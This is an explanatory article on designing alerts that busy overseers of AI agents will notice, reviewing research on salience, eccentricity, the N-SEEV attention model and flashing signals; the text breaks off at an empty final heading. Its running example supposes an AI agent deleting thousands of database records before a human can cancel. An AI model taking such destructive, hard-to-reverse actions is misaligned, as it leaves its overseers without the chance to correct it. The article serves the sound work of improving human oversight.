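# Designing alerts that a human overseer notices: signal type, salience and distraction

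## What an alert has to do, and how its success is measured

An alert is a signal meant to make a person look at something now. It may be a flashing light, a coloured label, a moving shape, a tone or a vibration. Designers use alerts where a machine runs mostly by itself but a person, the overseer, is still responsible for monitoring and correcting it. The overseer is usually busy with other work, called the primary task, and the alert has to draw them away from it without doing more harm than good. Researchers have studied this problem for decades in aircraft, air traffic control, cars and hospitals. People who supervise AI systems now face a version of it.

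Suppose an analyst is writing a report on one screen while three AI agents work on another screen to the left. One agent, which is tidying a customer database, has started to delete several thousand records that it classes as duplicates. The analyst has one minute to cancel before the deletion becomes permanent. A small notice appears in the agent's window while the analyst is halfway through writing a sentence.

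For *ParallelPilot* (2026), Long, Shi and colleagues interviewed 14 software developers who run several coding agents at once, most commonly three. The signals these developers most reliably missed were errors and requests for clarification, which needed an immediate response. Some returned to a window to find that an agent had been waiting for an answer to a question. *JarvisBench* (2026), a study of assistants that pass messages between people and working agents, notes that an agent that needs a human decision "cannot ensure that the user is watching". The overseer is often also the user. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), that person has to pursue their own goal while also giving permission for the agent's actions, checking its accuracy and foreseeing the consequences.

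### The stages of a response

The analyst first has to perceive the notice and shift their attention, and usually their eyes, to it. They then have to understand what it is about, decide whether to cancel the deletion, and find the right window and button to act on that decision. Finally, they have to return to their half-written sentence, which they probably need to reread by then.

The early stages depend heavily on the physical signal. Salience is the power of a signal's physical properties to draw attention, apart from the viewer's goals. A yellow badge is highly salient on a grey toolbar but barely salient among twenty other yellow badges. An analyst waiting for one particular agent may spot a faint change in its window, but because of that goal rather than the change's salience. Eccentricity is the angle between the point a person is looking at and the signal. If the analyst sits 70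 cm from the screen and a notice appears 40 cm to the left of the sentence being read, its eccentricity is about 30 degrees. An onset is the sudden appearance of a new object. A box that pops up over an empty part of the screen is an onset, but a status line changing from "running" to "waiting" is not, because the line was already there.

Kara Latorella, of NASA's Langley Research Center, put a similar sequence into a model of how people manage interruptions and tested it on flight-deck work. In her model, a person may also fail to detect an alert, detect it without understanding it, or understand it and decide to continue with their current task. If they do act on it, they may switch to it immediately or wait for a convenient point. An experimenter who records only button presses cannot tell whether the analyst never saw the notice, misread it, or saw it and sensibly put it off. These cases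 need different remedies, since a stronger signal would help an analyst who never saw the notice but not one who misread it.

A change to the signal can even speed up one stage and slow down the next. Einhäuser, Neubert and colleagues (2024) found this with an eye tracker in *High visual salience of alert signals can lead to a counterintuitive increase of reaction times*. Their participants watched a small square in the middle of a screen and pressed a button to report whether it had a gap on the left or the right. In one trial out of eight, another square appeared off to one side, with a gap at the top or bottom, and they had to answer that one before continuing. A frame around the new square and a tone on the same side served as the alert. The gap was so small that participants had to look straight at it.

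In the first experiment, with 20 participants, the researchers varied the contrast of the frame and the loudness of the tone. Participants looked at the alert sooner when the frame was stronger or the tone louder, and the two effects were about the same size. Louder tones also led them to answer faster. With stronger frames, they took longer to answer once they had looked, which cancelled much of the time they had gained. This is probably because a bright frame is no longer useful once people are looking at the alert, and it distracts them from what they need to read inside it.

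A later experiment tested this explanation by changing the frame's contrast while the participant's eyes were still moving towards it. High contrast sped up responses when it came before the eye movement but slowed them when it came after. In the first experiment, the delay between the faintest and the strongest frame was only about 10 to 20 milliseconds, which is too small to justify redesigning a control room. But these delays undermine the common assumption that people respond sooner to whatever they look at sooner.

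### The dual-task experiment

Much of the evidence on alerts comes from dual-task experiments, in which people do a primary task and must also respond to occasional signals. Imbert, Hodgetts and colleagues (2014) ran a typical one, reported in *Attentional costs and failures in air traffic control notifications*. Thirty air traffic specialists, most of them engineers and five of them controllers, guided an aircraft along a route on a large simulated radar display and entered new values, mainly altitudes, when instructions appeared. Meanwhile, 40 alerts, eight in each of five visual designs, appeared beside other aircraft at least 15 degrees away from the one being guided. Participants had to click on the aircraft concerned. If they didn't, the alert stayed on the screen for about 20 seconds on average.

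One session of this kind yields measures for most of the stages. The time to first look runs from when the alert appears until the eyes land on it, and covers registering the signal and shifting attention. The response time runs from the same moment until the click. The difference between the two is the time for understanding, deciding and acting. Researchers use "detection time" for either interval, so anyone comparing two studies has to check which one each study measured. The miss rate is the share of alerts that get no response within the time allowed.

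Primary-task accuracy, here the share of guidance instructions that participants entered correctly, shows how much the alerts interfered with their other work. It ranged from roughly 75% to 90% across the five designs. Imbert and colleagues had told participants to put the alerts first, even in the middle of an entry, so some loss of accuracy was to be expected. If participants had prioritized the guided aircraft instead, they would probably have done better on the primary task and worse on the alerts.

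The return to work after an alert should be measured separately. Altmann and Trafton (2004), in *Task Interruption*, had 96 students play a planning game about supplying and sending out tanks, and repeatedly switched them to a different task for 30 to 45 seconds. The students took 3.8 seconds to make their next move after an interruption, compared with 1.9 seconds between moves without one. Altmann and Trafton call this delay the resumption lag. It is one part of the resumption cost, which also includes the errors that an interruption adds. They call the time between an alert and the start of the interrupting task, such as the seconds while a phone rings, the interruption lag.

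Total scores in the game varied too much to show any pattern. Altmann and Trafton see a general weakness in such overall measures, because people can make up for interruptions by working more efficiently between them. A study that measures only the day's output may therefore find no harm from interruptions, even if each one disrupted the work.

### What an average leaves out

An alert that nobody answers has no response time, so it isn't counted in the average. Suppose each alert flags a deletion for review, and overseers answer all 100 alerts of one design in four seconds each. With another design, they answer 90 in three seconds each and never answer the other ten. The second design has the better average response time, even though ten deletions go through unreviewed.

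The radar experiment shows how this can happen with real data. Participants answered 95% of the alerts within 6.4 seconds, well inside the 20 seconds that each alert stayed up, but they missed 41 of the 1,200 (3.4%). Even that figure understates the problem, because all 41 misses came from two of the five designs, both of which relied on coloured text. Those two had a combined miss rate of about 8.5% (41 of 480), while the other three had no misses. One of the coloured-text designs was the blinking label that air traffic control already used for its high-priority conflict alerts.

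Misses are also unlikely to be random. One developer whom Long and colleagues interviewed monitored three sessions with peripheral glances and occasionally missed alerts when absorbed in one of them. Inattentional blindness, the failure to notice a visible thing because attention is on something else, becomes more likely as the primary task grows more demanding. The alerts missing from the average response time will therefore tend to be those that arrived when the overseer was busiest, and some of those may be the serious ones. Response times therefore need to be reported with the miss rate, where a miss is any alert not answered by a deadline taken from the real situation, such as the analyst's 60 seconds.

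Laboratory miss rates may also understate how often real overseers miss alerts. Forty alerts in about 20 minutes is one every 30 seconds, and people who see alerts that often come to expect them. Einhäuser and colleagues think the high frequency of their alerts helped keep misses low. An overseer whose agents rarely need help may wait hours for an alert.

### Noticing an alert and judging it

If the analyst answers the notice within the minute, the result is a hit; if not, it is a miss. A false alarm is an alert raised when nothing is wrong, as when the records really are duplicates and the deletion is harmless. (Engineers apply the same words to the detector behind the alert. In that usage a miss is a real fault for which the detector raises no alert at all.)

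Under this scoring, an analyst who turns to the database window after five seconds, skims the notice and lets a ruinous deletion proceed has produced a hit. The response shows that the analyst noticed the alert, but not whether they judged its content correctly. Most experiments with flashes and tones do not test that judgment, because the correct answer is a simple button press. Oversight needs both noticing and correct judgment. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) calls oversight effective when people can detect a system's errors and also intervene appropriately.

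An alert can help overseers notice that an agent needs them without helping them redirect it. Long and colleagues gave 16 developers matched coding tasks with and without a dashboard on which an agent's card turned yellow and blinked when the agent needed input. With the dashboard, the developers' ratings of how well they noticed that agents had finished or needed them rose from 3.63 to 6.19 on a seven-point scale. They also completed more work, averaging 5.69 of six tickets compared with 4.19 without it. But their ratings of whether their interventions had redirected the agent rose only from 3.94 to 4.13, and their ratings of their sense of control only from 3.94 to 4.31. Neither change was statistically significant. Nine of the 16 said the dashboard made no difference to how easily they could verify the agents' output.

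With 16 people, the trial could have missed a modest improvement in control, and the developers reported all these ratings themselves. The dashboard also included a planning tool and automatic logs, so the trial cannot isolate the effect of the blinking card. But the interviews suggest why noticing and judging did not go together. One developer described tending to keep going forward and inspect the agents' work less deeply. Long and colleagues also cite a larger study in which 56% of developers accepted malicious code despite explicit warnings.

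### What carries over from cockpits and control rooms

Few experiments have tested alerts for AI supervision, so most of what follows comes from older fields. Like the analyst, an air traffic controller has to watch several processes at once, any of which can go wrong. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) treats the oversight of many agents as the allocation of scarce attention, and links it to alarm management and to supervisory control, the study of people who monitor automated machinery. Long and colleagues also took their concepts from supervisory control. Overseers' eyes work the same way in every field, so a flash at 30 degrees falls on the same part of the retina whether it concerns an aircraft or a database.

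Alerts in air traffic control and alerts about AI agents differ mainly in what the overseer has to do after noticing them. A conflict alert in air traffic control rests on a fixed rule, and the controller can see the aircraft on the radar screen. In the system that Imbert and colleagues describe, the rule is a minimum separation of 9 km horizontally and 300 m vertically. An AI agent's errors are often in open-ended text, or in actions that each look reasonable on their own, and a person may need minutes to judge them. Faas and colleagues gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check 82 test answers that an AI model had graded, which leaves less than 15 seconds for each. Participants often went through the answers one at a time, and found this ineffective and frustrating.

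Agents that take actions are even harder to oversee. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) point out that users have to assess an agent's actions as well as its output. The 17 experienced developers they interviewed had difficulty reviewing the code their agents produced, and some took passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. Agents' speed also makes oversight harder. According to measurements that Long and colleagues cite, coding agents write 34 to 47 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second, while an adult reads about five.

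An alert disrupts the overseer's other work more when it takes longer to judge. Monk, Trafton and Boehm-Davis (2008), in *The Effect of Interruption Duration and Demand on Resuming Suspended Goals*, found that people took longer to resume a task after longer and more demanding interruptions. They tested interruptions of up to about a minute, so applying their result to five minutes spent reading an agent's log is an extrapolation. *Calm Agent* (2026) proposes that the timing and prominence of an agent's request should depend on the consequences of delay and on what the user is doing, so that questions that can wait remain available unobtrusively.

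The analyst has to answer by a deadline, so the longer the judgement takes, the more it matters to notice the alert quickly. If the analyst needs 50 seconds to work out whether the records are really duplicates, only ten remain for everything else. Participants in the radar experiment responded about three seconds later to the coloured text than to the animated designs. That delay might be tolerable in a cockpit-style task that takes one click, but it would use up nearly a third of the analyst's remaining ten seconds.

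## Why people miss signals that are in plain view

The alerts that participants missed in the radar experiment were in plain view. People can miss such alerts because their eyes pick up too little far from where they are looking, or because their attention is on something else when the alert arrives.

### What the eye can make out away from the point of gaze

People see fine detail only in a small area around the point they are looking at. Imbert and colleagues divide the visual field into the fovea (up to 2 degrees from that point), the parafovea (2 to 5 degrees) and the periphery (everything beyond). For the analyst, who sits 70 cm from the screen, the periphery begins about 6 cm from the word they are reading, so most of the screen is peripheral at any moment.

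Visual detail fades quickly away from the point of gaze. As a rule of thumb, the smallest letter a person can read is twice as tall at 2 degrees from that point as at the point itself, and it grows by the same amount with every further 2 degrees. At 70 cm, someone with normal sight can just read a 1 mm letter by looking straight at it. At 30 degrees, where the agent's notice appears, the letter would have to be about 16 mm tall. That is several times the size of ordinary screen text, so the analyst can't read the notice without turning their eyes to it.

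Colour vision also weakens away from the centre of gaze, but more for some colours than others. According to research that Imbert and colleagues cite, people see green very poorly at 30 degrees but can still distinguish yellow well. Sensitivity to change over time declines less. Away from the fovea, the retina pools signals from many receptors, which blurs shape and position but preserves changes in brightness. People can therefore notice that something flickered or moved at the edge of vision without knowing what it was.

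A signal can be too weak for peripheral vision even when people are waiting for it. Werneke and Vollrath (2011), in *Signal evaluation environment*, tested car warning signals by showing them about 50 degrees from participants' main task, roughly where a car's centre console would be. Participants knew that signals would appear and had to press a key as soon as they noticed one. In an experiment with 12 sizes of signal, three of the five participants took more than three seconds to respond to one size, which Werneke and Vollrath concluded was too hard to see.

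### When attention is elsewhere

People can also miss a signal that their eyes register. Ettwig and Bronkhorst (2013), in *Attentional Requirements on Feature Search Are Modulated by Stimulus Properties*, separated this failure from the sensory one by showing people the same images with and without a second task. Fourteen students watched letters appear in the middle of a screen at about twelve per second. A ring of striped patches appeared around the letters for 160 milliseconds, 5.3 degrees of visual angle from the center. In half the trials, the stripes on one patch ran at right angles to the rest. The students had to report whether there was an odd patch.

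People judging whether a ring of patches contained an odd one were correct 94.9% of the time when they could ignore the letters that were also shown. When they also had to identify the one white letter among the black ones, they were correct only 83.3% of the time. Their error rate more than tripled, although the images were the same. These errors include reports of an odd patch that wasn't there, so the miss rate alone may differ. The drop in accuracy had disappeared when the ring came 640 milliseconds after the white letter.

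The letter task had little effect on the detection of more salient signals. When the odd patch moved instead, students detected it 99.4% of the time without the letter task and 98% with it, a difference too small to be reliable. They detected a patch in a different colour equally well. But when Ettwig and Bronkhorst weakened the movement and colour until they were as hard to detect as the odd stripes, the letter task again reduced detection, though by less, for patches that appeared at the same moment as the white letter. A busy person can therefore notice a strong signal when they would miss a weak one, at least at 5 degrees and when they expect the signal.

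Overseers often don't expect the signal, which makes inattentional blindness much more likely. The best evidence comes from pilots. *Identifying Black Swans in NextGen* (Wickens, Hooey and colleagues, 2009) pooled 25 realistic flight simulator studies of unexpected events, such as another aircraft moving onto the runway or a warning light coming on. Pilots missed 32% of these events on average.

Wickens and colleagues separated truly surprising events, which were the first or only abnormal event in a study, from those that followed an earlier one. Outside the window, pilots missed 50% of the truly surprising events but only 23% of the later ones, presumably because after one abnormal event they knew that others might follow. But inside the cockpit, pilots missed 41% of both kinds. Wickens and colleagues found this surprising and suspected that other differences between the studies had hidden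 the effect.

Expectations also determine where people look. In accident research that Werneke and Vollrath review, drivers turning right at a junction mostly looked left, where cars with the right of way would come from. Many who hit a cyclist coming from the right said they had not noticed the cyclist at all. Other drivers had looked toward the other vehicle and still failed to see it. A brighter signal may help drivers who are looking the wrong way by drawing their eyes to the danger, but drawing the eyes doesn't help drivers who are already looking at it.

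### Narrowing of attention

Under heavy load, people may concentrate on one part of their work and neglect the rest, which researchers call attentional narrowing or tunnelling. A display called a highway in the sky, which draws the planned route as a path for the pilot to steer along, seems to have this effect. In the pooled studies, pilots missed 55% of truly surprising outside events with the display and 33% without it.

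Part of the difference comes from where the pilots look. In a simulation reported in *Identification of Pilot Performance Parameters for Human Performance Models of Off-Nominal Events* (Gore, Hooey and colleagues, 2010), the highway display cut the share of time spent looking out of the window from 20% to 10%. The lower figure is close to what researchers have measured in real pilots.

Pilots can miss outside events even while looking outside. A head-up display projects flight information onto the pilot's view through the windscreen. In the pooled studies, pilots missed 36% of outside events with a head-up display and 27% without one. Gore and colleagues think the projected symbols partly hid the events. An alert system that overlays information on the overseer's work could have the same drawback.

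### Mode changes in the cockpit

An airliner's automation works in modes, such as holding an altitude or climbing at a set speed, and it can switch between them by itself. A small text label on the instrument panel shows the current mode and changes when the mode does, much as the status line in an agent's window changes from "running" to "waiting".

Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens (2007) studied whether pilots notice when the automation changes mode. Twenty experienced Boeing 747-400 pilots flew a one-hour scenario in a full simulator that included several difficult automation events. The researchers tracked the pilots' eyes, recorded their actions and examined how well they understood the automation. The pilots watched basic flight values, such as speed and altitude, far more than the mode labels. They often failed to notice automatic mode changes or to check that a mode they had selected themselves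 had taken effect.

Some pilots looked at a label but did not work out what the new mode meant for the aircraft. The researchers blamed both the displays, which made the automation's behaviour hard to see, and gaps in the pilots' understanding of complex modes.

In a simpler laboratory experiment, Nikolic, Orr and Sarter (2004) tested how well participants noticed simulated mode changes. They varied the signal's distance from the centre of the participants' work, the colour of its surroundings and the movement around it. The onset of a signal normally stands out because nothing else near it is changing. They found that it stands out less when the background has a similar colour or other things nearby are moving. Text scrolls continuously in the window of a working AI agent, so an alert that is easy to see in a still mock-up may be much harder to notice there.

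### The N-SEEV model of noticing

Salience, distance and expectation can all determine whether a person notices an alert, so a designer needs a way to weigh them against each other. N-SEEV, a computer model of where people look and what they notice, is meant to do this. The name stands for noticing, salience, effort, expectancy and value. *Modeling the control of attention in visual workspaces* (Steelman, McCarley and Wickens, 2011) describes a later version.

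Salience in the model can belong to a place as well as to an event. Effort is the cost of moving attention there, which grows with distance. Expectancy is how often the person expects something to change in that place, and modellers usually estimate it from how often things do change there. Value is the importance of the task that the information serves. In the simplest version, the attractiveness of each place is

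attractiveness = salience + expectancy + value − effort

The place the person is already looking at also has an attractiveness score, with an effort of zero. The chance that the eyes go to a given place next is that place's share of the total score. If staying and moving both score 2, each has a 50% chance.

Gore and colleagues score the effort of moving attention as 1 within a display, 2 to an adjacent display, and 3 across a display in between. They usually give sounds the maximum salience score, since people can hear them wherever they are looking.

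The full model replaces some of these scores with calculations. It works out how salient a change is by comparing images of the display before and after the event. It also gives less weight to events far from where the person is looking, and can shrink the field of view to represent stress or heavy mental work. It then simulates a series of eye movements to predict the share of attention each display receives, how likely the eyes are to move between any two displays, and how many eye movements occur before the person looks at a new signal (Steelman-Allen, McCarley and colleagues, 2009, *N-SEEV*).

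Results vary between runs because the simulated pilot may be looking near the signal or far from it when it appears. Gore and colleagues ran each scenario 1,000 times, allowing half a second for each eye movement and the look that follows it. They counted an event as missed if the pilot had not looked at it within 15 eye movements, or 7.5 seconds.

### A near alert and a far one

The simple version of the model can compare two positions for the analyst's deletion notice, using invented scores. The report scores 6 for expectancy, because the text changes with every keystroke, and 3 for value, for a total of 9. The notice also scores 3 for value, but 0 for expectancy, because the agents rarely need help, and 1 for salience. Its effort score is 3 in the agent's window, across another display, and 1 next to the report.

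| Alert | Salience | Expectancy | Value | Effort | Total | Chance per eye movement | Missed after 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 10% | 21% |
| Near | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 25% | 1% |
| Far, more salient | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 25% | 1% |
| Far, more expected | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 25% | 1% |

The far notice has a total of 1 against the report's 9, so the analyst has a one in ten chance of looking at it with each eye movement. The chance of missing it in 15 eye movements is 0.9 to the power of 15, or about 21%. Moving the notice next to the report raises the notice's total to 3 and cuts the chance of missing it to about 1%. On average, the analyst would look at the far notice after five seconds and the near one after two.

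The last two rows of the table show what the model implies for a designer. Because the scores add up, lowering effort by two points has the same effect as raising salience or expectancy by two points. A designer who can't make an alert brighter without disrupting other work can move it closer to where the overseer is looking, or give the overseer a reason to expect it. For example, an agent could announce at the start that it will soon begin deleting records.

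The full model gives a similar result for position. In simulations by Gore and colleagues, pilots missed a grey signal 57% of the time when it was low in the cockpit, far from the main flight display, and 22% of the time when it was just below that display. Making the near signal amber or red reduced the miss rate only to 18%. Gore and colleagues did not report results for a red signal in the far position, so it is unclear whether colour would have helped more there.

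In *Modeling the control of visual attention in complex workspaces*, Steelman-Allen (2011) tested position and expectancy with people as well as in the model. Her participants steered along a highway in the sky while watching for alerts in the periphery. She varied how far from the centre the alerts were, how salient and expected they were, and how demanding the steering was. She recommends placing rare critical alerts close to the main display but away from anything else that moves, and positioning expected alerts according to how quickly they need a response.

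Designers can also attach the signal to something people already watch. *Augmented visualization cues on primary flight display* (2019) describes a cockpit display that marks a mode change with a green border around the speed, altitude or heading it affects. Pilots identified modes faster and more accurately with it than with the traditional display. Similarly, if an AI agent is about to delete a customer record that the analyst overseeing it is citing in a report, the interface might mark that record.

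### How well the model predicts what people notice

N-SEEV fits the data its developers used to refine it well. In *NT-SEEV*, Wickens, Sebok and colleagues (2009) report a correlation of 0.85 (1 would be a perfect match) between predicted and measured attention in a 747 cockpit. The correlations were above 0.95 for differences in how quickly and how often people noticed mode changes. Steelman and colleagues found that their version predicted the effects of similar colours, eccentricity and moving surroundings on misses and response times.

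The noticing data came from the experiment by Nikolic and colleagues, however, and the developers had adjusted the model repeatedly to find the settings that matched those data best. The pooled simulator studies were a harder test, because the events were unexpected and the data were new to the model. Wickens and colleagues compared six measured miss rates with the model's predictions. Only five of the six were different conditions:

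| Event | Measured miss rate | Predicted miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Outside, truly surprising | 50% | 39% |
| Outside, after an earlier event | 23% | 29% |
| In the cockpit, after an earlier event | 41% | 48% |
| Outside, truly surprising, with highway display | 55% | 41% |
| Outside, truly surprising, without highway display | 33% | 28% |

Every prediction was within 14 percentage points of the measured value, and the model predicted the direction of each effect correctly. But it underestimated how much harder truly surprising events are to notice, which matters for overseers whose agents rarely fail. The predicted difference between the first two rows was 10 points, and the measured difference was 27. Wickens and colleagues suggest that a first failure may be a different kind of event from later ones. They also note that more of the studies with truly surprising events used the highway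 display, which would have raised the measured figure.

The overall correlation of 0.73 counts the condition in the second row twice, because two of the three comparisons used it. Counting it once lowers the correlation to about 0.67, and with only five points, chance alone would produce one at least that strong about a fifth of the time. In a conference paper on the same work, *Predicting Pilot Performance in Off-Nominal Conditions*, Wickens, Hooey and colleagues (2009) acknowledge that they tested the model on existing data from conditions they had selected. That paper also reports the opposite effect of location, with pilots missing 55% of events outside and 19% inside. The model's support for placing alerts in the forward view therefore depends on which studies the researchers pooled and how.

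Many of the inputs also depend on judgement. One of the model's developers set the importance and rate of change of 15 cockpit areas for the simulations. Gore and colleagues accept that critics could call these settings arbitrary, or say that a model with so many adjustable numbers can fit any data. They followed published rules where they could, but had no time to test how much the uncertain settings affected the results. A designer who applied the model to AI agents would have to guess even more of these numbers.

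The time limit for a miss matters just as much. Wickens and colleagues set it at 7.5 seconds, and their only firm basis was that this value fitted the data best. In the invented example, extending the limit to 10 seconds would cut the far alert's miss rate from 21% to 12%, and extending it to the analyst's full minute would cut it almost to zero. Yet people in the radar experiment missed alerts that stayed up for about 20 seconds. The model does not explain why a person who fails to notice a signal at first may never notice it, and the time limit stands in for that explanation.

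Average noticing times can mislead in simulations as they do in experiments. Gore and colleagues simulated a pilot dealing with an engine failure in heavy traffic, then halved the pilot's field of view to represent the mental load. The predicted miss rate for outside events rose from 64% to 83%, but the average time to notice fell from 3 seconds to 2.5. The average probably fell because the events the simulated pilot still noticed were the easy ones.

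N-SEEV also treats looking at a signal as noticing it. *Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness* cites the 747 study as evidence that pilots can look at an indication without being aware of it or understanding it. Pilots can also be aware of something they have not looked at directly. If the analyst glances at the deletion notice while thinking about the next sentence, the model counts the notice as noticed, even if the analyst goes back to writing and the records disappear.

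## Sudden appearance and flashing compared with steady light

The sudden appearance of something, such as a notice in an agent's window, is called an onset, and it can draw attention even from people who are trying to look at something else. A flashing alert repeats a kind of onset several times a second, so a person who misses the first may notice a later one.

### Why onsets capture attention

Yantis and Jonides (1984) compared letters that appeared suddenly with letters that did not. They first showed figure eights like those on a digital clock, then removed some of the strokes to turn them into letters. At the same moment, one more letter appeared in an empty place. People searched for a particular letter, which was no more likely to be the new one than any other. When it was the new one, they found it about equally fast however many letters were on the screen, which suggests that they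 checked the new letter first. When it was one of the others, the search took longer the more letters there were.

The new letter differed from the others in two ways, and researchers have argued since then about which one matters. It was an object that had not been there before, and it caused a larger change in luminance (the amount of light coming from that spot), since the figure eights only lost a few strokes. Some researchers think attention follows the sudden change in light (the luminance account), while others think it goes to the new object even if the light hardly changes (the new-object account). Yantis and Hillstrom (1994) supported the new-object account when they found that new objects captured attention even if they matched the luminance of their background.

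Du, Qi and colleagues (2013), in *Dual Processes of Oculomotor Capture by Abrupt Onset*, tracked people's eyes to separate the effect of a change in luminance from that of a new object. Twelve participants looked at four figure eights, which turned into letters as a fifth letter appeared. In two thirds of the trials, a mosaic pattern covered the display for 50 or 300 milliseconds just before the letters appeared. The light then changed everywhere at once, so the new letter no longer stood out by its change in luminance, but it was still the only letter in a place that had been empty.

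When the new letter was not the target, participants looked at it first in about 32 of 64 trials without the pattern and in 19 or 20 with it. They looked first at a comparable old letter in about seven. Du and colleagues then told 16 other people that the new letter would never be the target. Without the pattern, these people still looked at the new letter first in about 15 of 64 trials, compared with about eight for an old letter. With the pattern, they looked at the new letter first in nine to eleven trials, which was not reliably more than for an old letter.

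Both accounts therefore seem partly right. A change in luminance pulls the eyes quickly and briefly, even when people know the object is irrelevant. A new object also gets slower, longer-lasting priority, but people can withhold this priority when they have no reason to look.

Other changes on a screen can hide an alert's change in luminance, as when a web page reloads just as the deletion notice appears. An eye movement can hide it too, because people see little while their eyes are moving. Du and colleagues describe experiments in which Brockmole and colleagues added an object to a picture of a real scene. People looked at the object later and less often if it had appeared while their eyes were moving. A steady alert has only one onset, so bad timing can make it much less likely to interrupt.

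### Capture by flicker

Even a well-timed onset may fail to capture attention if people are looking for something else. Folk, Remington and Johnston (1992) found that onsets captured attention when people were searching for something that appeared suddenly, but not when they were searching for a colour. If that result holds for alerts, an analyst reading a report might not notice one, because they aren't searching for sudden appearances. Later experiments have found that onsets can capture attention even during searches for colour, and researchers still disagree about this.

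Stolte and Ansorge (2021), in *Automatic capture of attention by flicker*, tested whether flicker could capture people's attention while they searched for something that did not move or change. The 48 participants looked for a vertical line among eight lines and reported whether it was red or green. Just before the lines appeared, a ring around each of the eight places pulsed in brightness. In half the trials, all the rings pulsed once a second, or at 1 hertz (Hz). In the other half, one ring pulsed at 5, 10 or 15 Hz instead. Participants knew that this faster ring did not indicate where the vertical line would appear.

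The odd ring still affected participants. When the rings stayed up for 380 milliseconds, participants answered 62 milliseconds sooner if a 15 Hz ring had surrounded the vertical line than if it had surrounded another line. The difference was 45 milliseconds at 10 Hz and 12 milliseconds at 5 Hz, though the 5 Hz difference was too small to be reliable. Participants were also 17 milliseconds slower when a 10 Hz ring had surrounded another line than when there was no odd ring, so the ring had drawn their attention to the wrong place.

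At the two faster rates, the effect was larger when the rings stayed up for 380 milliseconds than for 180. With a single onset, though, people have usually turned their attention away again by then. Stolte and Ansorge suggest that flicker works like a series of onsets and so produces a stronger signal. They also mention unpublished results in which a slow ring among fast ones drew attention just as well, so the difference from the neighbouring rings may matter more than speed.

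These experiments show that flicker can capture attention against a person's intentions. They provide much less evidence about how long a busy overseer would take to notice an alert, because the rings were only about 5 degrees from where participants were looking and the participants had no other work. The effect was also weakest at 5 Hz, the rate closest to those that are safe for alerts.

### Flashing and steady signals when people are busy

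In August 1986, an airliner and a small private plane collided over Cerritos, California, killing 82 people. The controller guiding the airliner said he had not seen the small plane on his radar display. Thackray and Touchstone (1990), in *Effects of Monitoring under High and Low Taskload*, took this accident as the starting point for a dual-task experiment at the US Federal Aviation Administration.

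Sixty-four students each spent two hours monitoring a simulated radar display of 16 aircraft. Their primary task was to spot pairs of aircraft on the same path at the same altitude, and they earned a bonus for doing so before an alarm went off. Half of them had 90 seconds before the alarm (low load) and half had 26 seconds (high load). Four times an hour, a small triangle also appeared among green dots of similar size. It represented an aircraft that had entered the airspace without permission, and participants had 90 seconds to report it by pressing a button.

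Each participant saw only one kind of triangle. Some triangles were green like the dots and differed from them only in shape, while others were red, flashing, or both. The flashing triangles went on and off four times a second.

| Triangle | Mean detection time | Missed, low load | Missed, high load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green, steady | 18.0 s | 2 of 64 | 9 of 64 |
| Red, steady | 10.4 s | 1 of 64 | 3 of 64 |
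| Green, flashing | 5.3 s | 1 of 64 | 0 of 64 |
| Red, flashing | 3.2 s | 0 of 64 | 0 of 64 |

Making the green triangle flash cut the mean detection time by 71%, while making it red cut the time by 42%. Participants missed 15 of 256 steady triangles and one of 256 flashing ones. Video recordings showed that during every miss their eyes were open and moving around the display. Thackray and Touchstone counted each miss as a detection time of 90 seconds, which raised the averages. Without the misses, flashing still cut the detection time by 61%.

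Flashing helped most in the conditions that slowed detection of steady signals. High load slowed the detection of steady triangles but not of flashing ones, and under low load the difference between the two was not statistically significant. Participants also took longer to find steady triangles near the corners of the display than near the middle, but position did not reliably affect how quickly they found flashing ones. Detection slowed in the second hour, but less for flashing triangles.

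The triangles appeared about once every 15 minutes, which is much closer to an AI overseer's experience than the alert every 30 seconds in the experiment by Imbert and colleagues. But participants had practised with the triangles and knew that more would come. The aircraft on the display also moved only once every six seconds, so there was little other motion to distract participants from the flashing.

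*Conspicuity of Target Lights* (Connors, 1975), a NASA study, found a similar advantage for flashing lights across a wider field of view. Participants sat in a dark room facing a wall of small lights that imitated stars. To simulate cockpit work, they had to look at a display below their line of sight every ten seconds and decide whether four digits added up to more than 19. Meanwhile, extra lights came on among the stars for three seconds each. Participants found the flashing lights more often and more quickly than the steady ones.

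The flash rate, which ranged from 1 to 4 Hz, made no significant difference, but brightness did, especially for steady lights. Thackray and Touchstone calculated from Connors's data that flashing cut detection times by up to 37% for dim lights and 25% for lights of medium brightness. Flashing made no significant difference for the brightest lights.

These two experiments suggest that flashing helps busy people because a flashing light still stands out after it first appears. A participant who was adding digits when a steady light came on would look up and see what seemed to be one more star. Similarly, a steady green triangle was hard to tell from the dots around it unless the participant saw it appear.

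People who are already watching for a signal gain little from flashing. In *Toward Performance Specifications for Flashing Warning Beacons*, Rea and Bullough cite one of their earlier experiments, in which people responded to a warning beacon equally fast whether it flashed or stayed on. Connors describes a study by Hambacher and Gallup in which participants responded equally fast to steady and flashing lights that appeared within their field of view, but faster to flashing lights that first appeared outside it. In both cases, they missed steady lights more often than flashing ones.

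A recent driving experiment also provides weak evidence in favour of flashing. In *Effect of AR-HUD Warning Information Presentation Modes on Driver Situation Awareness*, Shen, Qin and colleagues (2026) tested head-up display warnings on 12 students, who watched 12 simulated driving videos and braked when a hazard appeared. During the most absorbing secondary task, the students took 2.8 seconds on average to brake without flashing and 1.4 seconds with the best of three flashing patterns. However, each student saw each combination of warning and task only once, and response times without flashing varied so widely that a few very slow responses could explain much of the difference.

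The three patterns flashed for 25%, 50% and 75% of a two-second cycle, and Shen and colleagues recommend 50%. Students answered 71% of questions about the driving scene correctly with the 50% pattern and 59% with the 75% pattern. Shen and colleagues attribute the lower score to a higher flash frequency, but flashing for a larger share of the cycle does not raise the frequency. They also describe the non-flashing warning as one that neither flashed nor stayed on, so it is unclear what they compared the flashing with. A test of twelve people is too small to show which pattern is best, since the average response times for 50% and 75% differed by less than a tenth of a second.

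### Choosing the flash

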